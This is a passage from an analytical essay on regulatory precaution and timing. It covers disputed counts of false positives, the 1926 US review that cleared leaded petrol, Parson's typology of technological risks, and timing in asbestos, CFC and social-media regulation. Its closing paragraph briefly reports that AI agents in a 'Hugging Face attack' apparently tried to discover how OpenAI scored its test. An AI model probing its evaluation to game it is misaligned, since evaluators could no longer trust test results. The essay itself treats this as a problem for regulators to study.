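Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent warranted precaution. Their chapter builds on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), which Cox had already criticised in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). Cox welcomed the attempt to count false positives but argued that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated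 any harm, and that their criteria could count even a nonexistent risk as real. He said they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, a statistical association as proof of cause, or the lack of a known safe dose as evidence of danger.

The objection has merit. For example, the list classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe in ordinary amounts. The two conditions also make a false positive hard to establish, because it is difficult to prove that something causes no harm. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. A mistaken rule could therefore stay in the "uncertain" group indefinitely.

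The uncertain group is large enough to change the result. Excluding the 24 cases in which regulators never acted, critics considered only part of the risk or one risk offset another leaves 64. The share of false positives among these is 6 percent (4 of 64) if all 32 uncertain risks are real and 56 percent (36 of 64) if none is. The upper figure overstates bad regulation, since regulators probably never acted on some of the uncertain claims, such as the one that fizzy drinks cause cancer of the oesophagus.

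Neither figure measures how often precaution fails, because critics chose the 88 cases as examples of overreaction. Such a list should contain an unusually high proportion of false alarms, yet only four were clear-cut, which suggests that critics often exaggerate. But the list omits the drugs and crops that companies never tried to develop. The count also weights every case equally, though delaying a useful medicine can do far more harm than putting an unnecessary label on a sweetener.

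### The early review that cleared leaded petrol

Early scrutiny can also fail by approving a harmful product. American companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, in February 1923. They suspended sales in May 1925 after workers handling the concentrated additive died. By then they had distributed about 300 million gallons of treated fuel.

Later that month, the US Surgeon General held a one-day conference. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926) reports the findings of the committee that followed. The conference proceedings record that Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said the additive had killed between 11 and 15 men and poisoned 50 to 100 others. He worried more that lead accumulates in the body. He said many painters and printers already carried nearly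 as much as they could tolerate, so a little more from exhaust fumes could make large numbers of them ill. Chemists had also told him that other substances could prevent knocking.

Henderson pointed out that the Surgeon General had no power to permit or forbid the fuel, or even to spend money investigating it without an act of Congress. He said the law would have covered petrol if it had been a food.

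The committee had about seven months. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. It acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time, and warned that widespread use might create very different conditions. Longer experience, it said, might show that even small amounts of stored lead caused poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The committee therefore insisted that the investigation continue and asked for public money to pay for it.

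That follow-up never happened. Kovarik reports in *ETHYL* that nobody continued the independent investigations and that the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, financed decades of research instead. The safety rules were only proposals for individual states to adopt, according to *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*. Kovarik's 2005 article, also titled *ETHYL*, reports that 90 percent of American petrol contained lead from 1930 to 1976. Regulators began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s, after independent researchers had shown how widely the lead had spread and as evidence grew that it harmed children.

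The review was early by most standards, coming within three years of the first sale and long before most of the use. It also identified the right danger. It failed because opponents had to prove harm, which nobody could do in seven months for a poison that accumulates over years. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide 35 years later, the company had to prove the drug was safe.

The committee also did not examine the alternatives to lead, as Kovarik notes. If another fuel or additive would have worked at a modest extra cost, the possible harm that the committee itself described would have justified a ban under the decision rule. Another option was a temporary approval that would expire after five years unless independent researchers had measured the lead in people's blood by then. Instead, the official clearance probably made later control harder, because the industry could cite it for decades.

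### Which risks societies manage well

Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that strong control over a risk can make up for weak knowledge of it, and describes three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well.

In the first type, a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, so regulators can measure the pollutants and set limits. The second type is complex systems with precautions built into their equipment and routines, such as airliners and nuclear power stations. Engineers cannot calculate every failure, but backup systems and trained operators stop most failures from spreading, and there are few sites to inspect. Parson counts nuclear power as a success even after Chernobyl, which killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may kill about 4,000 more through cancer. For comparison, pollution from American coal power stations killed 13,200 people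 in 2010, by one estimate. The third type is risk from research, where public funders can set conditions and the scientists know one another.

Societies have had more trouble with three other types of risk. In the first, scientists discover a new way that an established product causes harm. Companies already depend on the product and can exploit honest disagreement about the science. In the second, the harm depends mainly on how people, companies or governments respond to the technology. Parson's examples include the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents. The third involves technologies with vague boundaries, such as AI and GM organisms. Each name covers many different activities, so a rule based on the name is likely to restrict some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones.

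The article's latest references date from 2016, so several later events are a fair test of it. The 2018 ruling on gene-edited plants and California's threshold for frontier AI models both led to the kind of errors Parson expected from vague categories. Australia's difficulty in keeping children off social media fits the article's warning about rules on behaviour.

The older cases fit less neatly. Recombinant DNA is one of Parson's examples of well-managed research, but routine experiments probably posed little hazard, so the case is a weak test of management. Parson places CFCs among the difficult risks because Molina and Rowland discovered a new mechanism of harm. That explains the 13-year delay but not the treaty's success, which owed more to the small number of producers and the availability of substitutes.

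Asbestos is the worst fit. Factory inspectors already knew that dust could ruin lungs, so asbestosis had a familiar mechanism and should have been among the easier risks to control. Regulators did eventually control it, as Parson expects for such risks, but the harm took so long to appear that millions of people had inhaled the fibres by then. A familiar mechanism therefore helps only if the harm appears soon enough for regulators to respond.

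Thalidomide fits the second type if that type covers law as well as engineering, because the American safety review was a routine precaution against unknown dangers. The leaded petrol review was not part of any such routine.

### Three ways in which timing matters

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* comes closest to explaining why timing matters differently for different risks. It separates harm that depends on flows of material and energy from harm that depends on social and political responses. CFCs and PCBs (long-lived chemicals once common in electrical equipment) were new, persistent and easily dispersed. The European Environment Agency argues that these properties were themselves warnings, because any problem the chemicals caused would take many years to go away. Stauffer and colleagues classify technological, societal and environmental hazards separately and describe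 a "pace mismatch" between rapid innovation and slower governance. The three-way contrast in timing below builds on these ideas, but it is inferred from the cases and nobody has tested it systematically.

For a technology, early control can change the design of the product and how far it spreads. Suppose a company sells 1,000 devices with a dangerous part in the first year, and sales double every year. After three years, 7,000 devices are in use, and a recall at $100 per repair costs $700,000. After ten years, about a million are in use, and the recall costs about $102 million. Other companies may also have built products around the device by then. Early control is therefore especially valuable for a technology, but only if somebody can recognise the dangerous part or at least require evidence that the parts are safe. Once a technology is entrenched, another year of delay may make less difference,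 because the expensive commitments already exist.

Ecological damage often accumulates, so there may be no date after which action stops being worthwhile. If a gas stays in the air for 100 years on average, each tonne causes about 100 tonne-years of exposure, whether a factory releases it in the fifth year of production or the fiftieth. Stopping a year sooner prevents the same exposure at either time if annual releases are constant, but it does not remove the gas already released. The same reasoning supports controlling persistent substances even when their effects are uncertain, because any harm they cause could last a long time.

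This pattern does not hold if an ecosystem can collapse. A fishery may survive years of heavy fishing and then fail in a single season, and the fish may never return. That makes the last year before the collapse far more important than any year after it. Governments are also likely to miss that chance to act. Parson cites the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours the more optimistic estimate. The people who benefit from heavy fishing are organised and present, while those who would lose from a collapse may not yet know they are at risk.

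In a society, the effect of a rule depends on how people respond to it and to one another. One example is the rebound effect, in which people use a product more because it has become cheaper to use. If a standard makes cars burn 30 percent less fuel per kilometre, drivers may travel further and lose up to a third of the saving, which could cut the reduction to about 20 percent. People can also respond to a technology before it arrives. Parson notes that the prospect of cheap methods for cooling the planet might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.

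The timing of a social rule may therefore matter less than how many people follow it at once, because people tend to stop following a rule when others ignore it. A regulator who acts before anyone understands how people are likely to respond can also make things worse, as the American children's privacy law did. The early period would be a good time to run trials with whole schools or towns.

The regression used to define the claim treats the hazard as fixed and timing as a separate variable. That is roughly right for asbestos, since the fibres are equally dangerous under any law. But the hazard of social media depends on who else uses the platform, and a rule can change that. A single interaction coefficient for both cases would therefore combine two different effects.

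### Cases that combine several kinds of timing

Most cases involve more than one of these processes. Governments controlled CFCs late in the technology's use, after decades of investment in refrigerators and factories. But the damage depended on how much CFC accumulated in the atmosphere, and acting in 1987 was still worthwhile because most of the possible accumulation lay ahead. Among the social responses, consumers helped by giving up spray cans, while the switch to HFCs and the secret production of CFC-11 created new problems that governments had to correct.

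Asbestos also leaves a stock in buildings as well as in lungs. A ban on new sales does not remove old insulation, which can release fibres whenever someone drills into it. Removing it can therefore prevent disease decades after a ban, but the work must be done carefully to avoid exposing the workers. Leaded petrol left a similar stock of lead in roadside soil.

Herbicide-resistant weeds combine all three processes. The seed was a technology that regulators could assess before sale. Farmers' reliance on a single chemical determined how quickly resistance developed. Resistance then spread through weed populations and did not disappear when farmers changed chemicals. An early rule requiring farmers to alternate methods of weed control would have addressed the behaviour that caused the damage. Banning the seed would also have prevented some of the damage, but it would have given up the seed's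 benefits.

A scheme with three processes can explain almost any outcome in hindsight, so it needs predictions that could fail. If social responses are as important as the contrast implies, the Australian age limit should work much better in schools where most pupils obey it than in schools where few do, even though the law took effect on the same day in both. If the difference is small after researchers account for other differences between the schools, the contrast is wrong or at least overstated for social media.

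AI is the hardest case to place. Developers can still change the design of their models, as with any young technology, but copies of published weights persist. People and companies also adapt to the models and to the rules. In the Hugging Face attack, the AI agents seem to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored its test. If that behaviour becomes common, regulators will have to allow for responses from the systems they test as well as from the people who build and use them.
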